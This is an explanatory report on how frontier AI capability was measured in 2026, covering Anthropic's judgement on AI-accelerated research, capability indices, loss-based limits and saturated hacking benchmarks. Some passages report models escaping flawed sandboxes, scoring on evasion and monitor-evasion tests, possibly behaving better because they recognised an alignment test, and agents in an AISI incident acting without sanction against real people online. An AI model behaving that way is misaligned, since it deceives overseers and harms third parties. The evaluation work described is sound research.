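m = u^ε

The exponent ε is the elasticity of progress with respect to research output. With an elasticity of 0.19, a 1% rise in output speeds up progress by about 0.19%. Anthropic did not publish its elasticity, but if a doubling takes a 40-fold gain, then:

2 = 40^ε

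ε = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.693 / 3.689 ≈ 0.19

m = 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

On these assumptions, Mythos Preview made progress about 30% faster. Anthropic's conclusion that the pace had not doubled holds even if the assumed elasticity is fairly far off, because the elasticity would have to be 0.5 for a fourfold gain to double progress. Its estimate of how much more gain a doubling would require is much more sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.3, a tenfold gain would be enough, and staff already reported a fourfold one.

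The formula also assumes that the elasticity stays the same as the gain grows from fourfold to 40-fold, but it might change. If a model became good at predicting which experiments will work, researchers would run fewer that fail, and the shortage of computing power would hold them back less. METR's testers and Anthropic's staff both found that recent models were weak at this kind of judgement, so improving it could matter more than another increase in coding speed.

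Averaging the answers with a geometric mean also understates the effect. Suppose half the staff become 1.6 times as productive and the other half 10 times. The geometric mean is 4, but if everyone started from the same level, total output would be 5.8 times as high. At the same elasticity, that gives a pace of about 1.4 times instead of 1.3, so this choice alone does not change the conclusion.

The survey answers may be too high. In comments that Anthropic printed in the September card, METR suspected that staff had overestimated their gains from Mythos Preview. An overestimate would strengthen the conclusion that progress had not doubled, but METR's doubt also shows how uncertain the calculation's starting number is.

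Records of output do not settle the question either. According to company figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, and a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. An eightfold gain in research output would give a pace of about 1.5 times in the formula above. But engineers can merge more code without learning more about how to build a better model, so the gain in research output could be much smaller.

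Anthropic's other arguments concerned a rise in its capability index, which showed its models improving faster than before. The company interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not given them significant help. It also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the rise could not show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. The measure can therefore give a warning only after a model has helped to build its successor.

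In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found real contributions, but they were smaller or different than staff had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias because it had investigated only positive claims. It would have missed contributions that nobody noticed or that staff described too modestly.

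### Later models and the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about Mythos Preview than it had been for any earlier model. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June 2026, reasoning that the model was not close to replacing research staff and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

In its August Risk Report, which covers its models together, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February. The company had become less confident because its most concrete tests had saturated and it saw early signs of possible acceleration. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also noted these signs and reported that the company did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos.

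The report introduced a test, CoBench, to measure how close models are to replacing Anthropic's researchers. The test gives a model the code, logs, documents and internal messages that existed at some point in the company's past. The model has to find the root cause of a technical problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved, and another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

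Mowshowitz gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so these figures are not shares of all the problems its engineers face. The filter lowers Mythos Preview's score in particular. Without it, Model 2's lead over Mythos Preview would probably be smaller than eight points, and Mythos Preview's lead over the newer Mythos 5 would probably be larger than 4.5 points.

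CoBench is a rule-out evaluation, like the tasks it replaced, but it uses real problems from Anthropic and still leaves models room to improve. If Anthropic chose the 85% threshold well, a score below it is evidence that a model cannot replace the company's researchers. A higher score would be much weaker evidence that it can, because researchers also decide which problems are worth solving. Mowshowitz agreed that Claude could not yet replace Anthropic's researchers, but he thought the 62.8% score was remarkably high and that the failures Anthropic reported seemed no worse than a junior employee's.

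By September, Anthropic had stopped running the old research tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on CoBench, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the lower score might be an artefact of the test, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations. The explanation is plausible, but it also shows that the company gave more weight to staff impressions than to the new test when the two disagreed.

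The doubling condition could also understate AI's contribution, because it compares the current pace of progress with the past pace. In the September card, Anthropic said it believed that its use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If progress would otherwise have slowed, perhaps because the easier improvements had run out, AI could be contributing a great deal while the overall pace stayed flat. To measure that contribution properly, Anthropic would need to know how fast it would have advanced without AI, which it can only estimate. The company also warned that its indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration.

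### Checking the judgement from outside

METR had raised the problem of evidence in May, before the August report, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined the February report's case about Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Although METR had seen non-public material from Anthropic, it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one on the report as it first received it and one anticipating changes that Anthropic was expected to make. Outside review can therefore improve the published argument, at least when the reviewer has access to the evidence.

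Most readers have no such access. Anthropic said its interviews about the causes of recent gains were its most direct evidence that AI had not driven them, but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail than it published. The public version of the August report omitted many of the company's leading indicators of acceleration because they were also sensitive. The April card printed examples of the model's failures, but the September card only summarised them.

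In the April card, Anthropic called the officer's judgement informed but conceded that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model did so well on any task clear enough to serve as a formal test. If the model's remaining weaknesses are in judgement and in long, ambiguous projects, a company cannot demonstrate them with a short, automatically graded task. But a company that had misjudged its model could give the same explanation, and a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell whether the judgement was right.

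Anthropic both writes the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. Mowshowitz did not much object to the August rewording of the automated-research threshold, but he expected Anthropic to change the wording or find some other way around it if a model technically crossed one of its thresholds in a way that seemed harmless. He also pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

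CoBench's 85% mark is a modest improvement because it commits Anthropic in advance to a number that would count against its conclusion. However, the test problems come from Anthropic's private code and messages, so outsiders cannot run the test without the company's cooperation.

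## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. It can track progress for longer than any one test because harder benchmarks still distinguish between models after easier ones saturate. It can also compare models that nobody has run on the same tests. Anthropic had to explain why its own index had begun to rise faster before it could conclude that AI had not sped up its research.

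The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI launched with nearly 40 benchmarks. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic built its own version and used it to check whether Mythos Preview broke from the past trend.

### How the index is calculated

The method is item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the index needs three kinds of number: the capability C of each model, the difficulty D of each benchmark, and a slope α for each benchmark. A logistic curve connects them:

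expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope is how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI expects benchmarks with steep slopes to saturate quickly, because a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. Benchmarks with shallow slopes can separate models over a wider range of capability.

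Software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Once a benchmark's difficulty and slope are known, a single score is enough for a rough estimate of a new model's capability. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, on which a new model scores 73%. Solving the formula for C gives:

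C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

C = 150 + ln(0.73 / 0.27) / 0.2 ≈ 155

The formula also predicts scores on tests the model has never taken. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, this model should score about 38%. Missing scores therefore don't prevent the calculation, which helps at launch, when a developer may have run the new model on only a few tests.

A model's estimated capability can change with the choice of tests. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used at earlier launches. The blog post *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that the values for older models shifted slightly, even though those models had not changed.

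A single number also hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on an index built only from software engineering benchmarks.

### Why the estimate is loose near the top

The term ln(score / (1 − score)) in the formula grows very quickly as a score approaches 100%. It rises by 0.70 between 98% and 99%, about as much as it does between 50% and 67% (0.71). One more correct answer out of a hundred can therefore count about as much in the index when a score is near 100% as seventeen more when it is near 50%.

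On the invented benchmark with a slope of 0.2, going from 50% to 51% adds 0.2 points to a model's estimated capability, while going from 98% to 99% adds 3.5. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so 3.5 points is about three months of progress. A wrong answer key for one of the hundred questions could therefore lower a model's score from 99% to 98% and make it look three months behind.

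The fit uses many benchmarks, and the harder ones constrain the estimate. The estimate is least reliable for a model near the ceiling on almost every benchmark. Epoch AI reported that when Gemini 3 Pro led the index with 154.0, its confidence interval extended 2.5 points below the score and 4.4 above. For o1, an older model in the middle of the range, the interval extended 2.4 points below and only 1.5 above. o1 failed many tests, so its capability could not be much higher than estimated, whereas Gemini 3 Pro failed fewer tests that could limit its estimate in this way.

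A perfect score is worse still, because the formula then gives an infinite capability. Analysts have to clip the score, replacing 100% with a slightly lower value. The choice of value matters because the gap between 99% and 99.9% is as large on this scale as the gap between 50% and 91%. In November 2026, Epoch moved the ECI to a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it as scores come in. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presented the change as a way to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. The same month, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reported that the clipping rule affected the new version's results.

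### Anthropic's version and the position of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's index, often called the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. *Epoch AI*, an online note about the organisation's own index, gives these figures and adds that the two indices are not comparable because too few results link the internal and public data. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index and 174 on Epoch's.

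The internal benchmarks give Anthropic more data, but outsiders can't check them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis of the Mythos Preview result, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more for its own benchmarks than for public ones, which would inflate the internal scores.

Item response theory places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so Anthropic could see which benchmarks were still hard for Mythos Preview. Most benchmarks were below the model's level, which means it should score above 50% on them, and close to 100% on those far below. Its index value therefore depended heavily on the few benchmarks at or above its level, much as its METR time horizon depended on five long tasks.

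### Testing for an acceleration

To test whether progress had sped up, Anthropic plotted the index values of its best models against their release dates. It chose a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divided the second slope by the first, so a ratio of 1 means the pace did not change.

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
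|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Progress speeds up after either breakpoint, but the estimated size of the speedup varies widely. The higher estimate is fragile because Mythos Preview was the only model after Opus 4.6, and it came 61 days later. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope after the breakpoint would have been about a third lower, and the ratio would have been about 2.9.

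Measuring how far Mythos Preview was above the old trend line is a steadier way to describe the jump. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also mentions that the writer Ramez Naam tried to convert the score to Epoch's public scale, where the jump looked less impressive. However, at least one of the older scores in his chart did not match Epoch's published figure.

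Anthropic accepted that the bend was real but, after interviewing the researchers involved, credited it to people rather than AI. The blog analysis suggests that Anthropic had also used more computing power to train a larger class of model. A new size class could raise the index once, after which progress would return to its earlier pace.

Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, fits that explanation. It was only 1.0 point above the old line, within the error bars. But this is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, since Anthropic's staff had been using it for only about seven weeks.

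Later models give a better test. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, collects figures that Anthropic published in December 2026. Claude Fable 5 (the same model as Mythos 5) scored 169.9, Fable 5.1 174.6, Opus 5.5 177.4 and Fable 5.2 179.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 140.5 in February 2025. If scores had risen 15 points a year from there, Anthropic's best model would have reached about 160 in June 2026 and 166 in November. Fable 5 scored ten points above the first projection, and Fable 5.2 scored thirteen above the second.

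Mythos Preview was therefore not a one-off jump. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 the index rose at about 23 points a year, roughly one and a half times the old pace and closer to the lower of the two slope ratios. A larger size class can't fully explain the gains, because Opus 5.5 is smaller than the Fable models and still scored 7.5 points more than Fable 5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 was also above the earlier trend for reasoning models on Epoch's public index.

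### Does a point always mean the same amount of progress?

Showing that progress has accelerated requires an index on which ten points represent the same amount of improvement at 150 as at 130, not just a ranking of models. Critics object that benchmark scores can't provide such a scale. They argue that the scores rank Mythos Preview above Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.6 above Opus 4.5, but the sizes of the gaps come from the logistic curve, which is a convention.

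If an analyst shrank every index point above Opus 4.6's value to a quarter of its size, the models would stay in the same order and most of the bend would disappear. The benchmark curves would no longer be logistic above that value, but real benchmarks don't have to follow a logistic curve.

Benchmarks change along with the models, because test-makers write new questions to distinguish the best models of the day. A new benchmark may cover a narrow or wide range of ability. Researchers using item response theory can separate changes in the models from changes in the tests only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. If that assumption is wrong, steady improvement could look like acceleration, or the reverse.

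Defenders can reply that a point has a definite meaning within the method. Each point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, ten points multiply the odds by about seven. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert any index value back into expected scores, so users can see what a gain means. The assumption about shape can also be tested where many benchmarks overlap, because a badly distorted scale would predict some of their scores wrongly.

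Epoch AI dated the 90% speed-up in its index to April 2024 and noted that growth in METR's time horizons, a separate measure, sped up by 40% in October 2024. The agreement is only rough, and both measures use tasks that a computer can grade, so the same distortion could affect both. But it would be odd for two quite different methods to show a speed-up within six months of each other if the models' rate of progress had not changed.

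The objection is much stronger against the bend at Mythos Preview, where there was one new model and most benchmarks were already too easy. It also weakens attempts to convert index points into other units. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the past relation between the index and time horizons to convert the jump into a predicted time horizon of 87 hours, which is above METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview.

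Epoch AI's test for acceleration uses a single breakpoint, which suits a sudden change. Epoch also acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual and need different methods.

### Kaplan's proposal to track several measures

The choice of measure became a policy question in November 2026, when Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss (log-perplexity measured before reinforcement learning). A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. Loss is useful for this purpose because it does not saturate as benchmarks do, and a company can measure it before the later stages of training.

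Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the data but noted that companies are hard to compare because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens. He also complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests without naming a concrete alternative. Four days later, on 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and named an alternative.

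His main argument against relying on loss uses OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Reinforcement learning had raised o3's ability with almost no change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. All three had a loss of 0.279, but their index values were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concluded that loss usually indicates the least a model can do but does not limit how capable it can be.

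The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. According to 凤凰网, Cotra and Denain found that the ECI had not accelerated to match the recent sharp drop in OpenAI's loss.

Kaplan's second argument is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) near the end of pretraining. The company would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low loss. To get a lower index value, it would have to make a worse product or misreport its results.

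He also expects a limit on loss alone to push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated alignment audit, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test.

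He therefore proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding three measures:

- a capability index such as the ECI, calculated after all training is complete;
- tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it;
- the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work people still oversee.

Evaluators embedded in the companies would check the results, including those for models that outsiders can't use. Under a related idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, companies would wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, which would give the evaluators time for these checks. Anthropic already had a starting point for the last of the three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks the share of AI research that AI performs,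 the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power.

The index is the weakest part of the plan as a basis for a fixed limit. The models that matter most are at the top of the scale, where estimates are least certain. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. Every value can move when analysts add or drop benchmarks, so an unchanged model could cross a limit of 190. A shared limit would also need tests that several companies can run, but Anthropic's version relies on private ones. Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings but OpenAI's models at their public ones.

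### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Training compute seems a simpler measure because it needs no test questions, and several laws use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models to regulate. According to Epoch AI, when the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of all training compute, and more of it reliably produced stronger models. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

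Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. He concluded that total training compute reflects capability much less well than loss does, because better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26. Companies would still need vast computing power for experiments and for producing training data, which a count of the operations in one run would not include.

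The finding worried people who hope to enforce international agreements by monitoring large computing clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, and feared that developers with smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the Mythos class could still be above 10^26, with only some of the Opus models below it.

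## Cybersecurity tests after the challenge sets were solved

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking skills. The model had saturated nearly all of Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests and nearly all the outside ones the company knew of, so those tests could no longer measure how skilled it was. During 2026, evaluators moved to real software and better-defended networks, but models solved some of the new tests almost as soon as they were ready.

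### From puzzles to real software

The least realistic tests come from hacking competitions. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a small system built for the purpose and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Cybench is a public set of 40 such challenges. Anthropic ran 35 of them ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved them every time. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the best models and began to consider whether to keep reporting capture-the-flag results.

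Harder challenges remained useful as tests for a little longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its own challenges by the skill they require. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

CyberGym tests whether a model can find and reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, given a general description of each. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on the 1,507 tasks, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic tried each task only once, but with so many tasks, chance would move each score by only about two percentage points either way, too little to explain the lead. The main weakness is that the flaws are already known, so training data may include the published details, and the description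 indicates roughly what to look for.

### The Firefox test and its two easiest bugs

Anthropic's Firefox test required the model to exploit flaws in a real program, version 147 of the web browser. Mozilla, the browser's developer, had since fixed those flaws. The model received 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, and had to turn a crash into the ability to run its own code. It got full marks for succeeding and half marks for partial control. Anthropic left out defences including the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so a success would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's machine.

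Opus 4.6 had managed such an exploit only twice in several hundred earlier attempts, while Mythos Preview did it very reliably. Anthropic examined the runs and found that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash category the run had started from. So although the test included five runs for each of 50 categories, it mostly measured whether a model could exploit either of those bugs.

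Anthropic then removed the crashes from those two bugs and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. These counts are small, but they are better evidence of the breadth of the models' skill than a success rate from 250 runs that nearly all used the same two bugs.

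Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable bugs. After reading a few transcripts, the company suspected that Sonnet had recognised these two as the best candidates, concentrated on them and failed. Without them, it explored more of the other bugs and had more success. The first version therefore mainly tested whether a model could exploit the two obvious bugs, while the second tested whether it could find and exploit less obvious ones. Someone who saw only Sonnet's two scores would wrongly conclude that the second version was easier.

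### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to link many steps, moving from machine to machine until it reaches a goal such as stealing data. Outside testers ran an early snapshot of Mythos Preview on private ranges for Anthropic. It was the first model to complete one of them. That range simulated an attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. The ranges contained common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, and had no active defenders.

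The model also failed two of the outside tests. It could not complete a cyber range that simulated operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. In a harder test, it found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, although it was very good at escaping sandboxes with known flaws or configuration errors.

Anthropic treated the industrial failure as a limit on how much the model had improved. AISI's results show why such a failure can be weak evidence of a limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the two ranges AISI had in spring 2026 as a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI estimates that the first, called The Last Ones, would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with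 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete the industrial range, Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result did not show whether it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI later received a newer snapshot of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this snapshot completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. If the two snapshots were equally able, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more important because one success is enough to show that a model can complete a task.

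The difference between snapshots also confused outside comparisons. Epoch AI combined cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three. Some people had argued that the two models were about equally capable, partly because results existed for both an early version of Mythos Preview and the much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April.

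### How the token limit changes a score

Evaluators limit how many tokens a model can use on each attempt, which keeps tests affordable. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. Anthropic's outside testers found the same. The scores are therefore lower bounds, and the model might have completed some of the tasks it failed if it had been given more tokens.

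In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, measured the effect. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points:

S(T) = S(T₀) + b × log₂(T / T₀)

Here S(T) is the success rate with a limit of T tokens, T₀ is a starting limit, and b is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so:

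b = (30 − 5) / log₂ 25 ≈ 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points per doubling

Another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase in the token limit, to 1.25 billion. AISI's runs with a 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so if cost rose in proportion, a run at the higher limit would cost around $250. An attacker who needs one success could easily afford that, but an evaluator who needs ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks would spend $250,000. The gains must eventually level off because success rates cannot exceed 100%, but AISI had not seen this happen on its ranges.

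A low token limit especially hides success on long tasks. AISI found that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer, and no model it tested completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a low limit makes progress look slower. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation.

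AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit when it tracks progress over time, because without it models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed the suite's six longest tasks, each over eight hours, on every attempt. The limit lets AISI compare models under equal conditions for longer, but the resulting horizon is a poor guide to what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

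AISI now recommends that evaluators report how the score changes as the token limit rises. If the curve has flattened, more tokens would probably not help. If it is still rising, the final score is too low. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score flattened within its usual budget, perhaps because models can't check medical advice the way they can test whether an exploit works.

The harness can matter as much as the token limit. In *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, Constantin (2026) reported that the consulting firm tested 18 models on breaking into a live network and that only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness then closed the gap, so the original ranking partly measured how well each model performed without good tools.

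### Harder tests, solved quickly

By July 2026, the press was reporting that hacking tests could not keep up with AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, described an Axios interview with David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, weeks before a US deadline for new testing standards. Slater said that his company's AI agents had beaten every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests useless. Armadin benefits if its agents seem formidable, but AISI, which doesn't sell such agents, was also running out of hard tasks.

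One solution is to replace the questions regularly. ExploitBench, which British and American government testers used in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives a model a known flaw and tests whether it can develop a complete exploit. The company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, from noze, reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on the original benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

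Astra's score may have dropped because it had learned about the older flaws in training, or because the newer flaws are harder to exploit. Testing a model trained before either set of flaws became public would help separate these explanations, because contamination could not explain a drop in its score. Either way, the rebuilt version can again distinguish between strong models, at least until models learn about the new flaws in training.

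AISI built harder networks. The designers of its earlier ranges had planted a route for the model to find. Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, has no planted route and follows many standard security practices. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

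AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the range's first use. Both models succeeded in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Because the success rate jumped from zero to 100%, the results don't measure how far the Astra models are ahead of Sol, or which Astra model is better. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate also remains uncertain, since a model with a rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty.

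The two Astra models still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve the range, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Evaluators can keep comparing time and cost after every model passes, but these measures show only how efficiently a model attacks this network, not whether it could break into a harder one.

The test also had faults that made it easier than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start, as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI plans to test break-ins from outside separately in the next version. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for an attack, so models faced no penalty for conspicuous activity.

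That omission could matter a great deal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 100% of attempts at short tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but scored only 52% on evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If evasion skills have improved so little, a range with active defenders might still show differences between models that Zero Energy cannot tell apart.

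AISI has tests that other strong models have not passed. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, has published the model's weights, so anyone can run it and remove its safeguards.

Realistic testing has also become riskier for testers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in 10 of 122 runs in July, agents took unsanctioned action on the open internet against real people and organisations. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI then tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most testing around the start of October. It allowed no internet access during the Zero Energy test.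 Testing offline is safer, but it may understate what a model could do, because a real attacker would have online tools and information.

### Can finding unknown flaws serve as a measurement?

Anthropic responded to saturated benchmarks by giving more weight to work on real software. Mythos Preview had found zero-days, flaws unknown to a program's developers, in major operating systems and web browsers. This is strong evidence of ability because a flaw that nobody has discovered cannot be in the training data. Finding one is also part of what a real attacker would do, so testers don't have to argue that a puzzle represents real attacks well.

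The number of flaws a model finds is much less useful as a score because it rises with the number of programs searched, the tokens used and the number of people available to check the results. Once a program's developers fix a flaw, the next model to search that program has one fewer to find. A model that finds fewer flaws than its predecessor might therefore be as good or better.

A model's failure to find an unknown flaw is also hard to interpret, because the program may contain no flaw that an attacker can use. A search for unknown flaws is therefore a poor rule-out evaluation.

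Evaluators can make the search for flaws repeatable by preserving an old version of the program, as Anthropic did with Firefox 147. But that test used crashes that Opus 4.6, a weaker model, had found. It measured how well Mythos Preview could exploit those flaws and left out any subtler ones that only Mythos Preview could have discovered.

Irregular's FrontierCyber comes closer to a proper measurement of discovery. It gives models a security goal on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws and a result that testers can verify. Some challenges require a new flaw, while others can be solved with a known one. Irregular sorts the 226 challenges by predicted difficulty and ran both OpenAI models on the same snapshot of the benchmark:

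| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 challenges to Sol's 34, a clear improvement. The difficulty ratings are less convincing, because Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Experts may find it difficult to predict how hard an unknown flaw will be to find. Better models could still score higher on the elite challenges, but nobody can be sure that all of these challenges have a solution.

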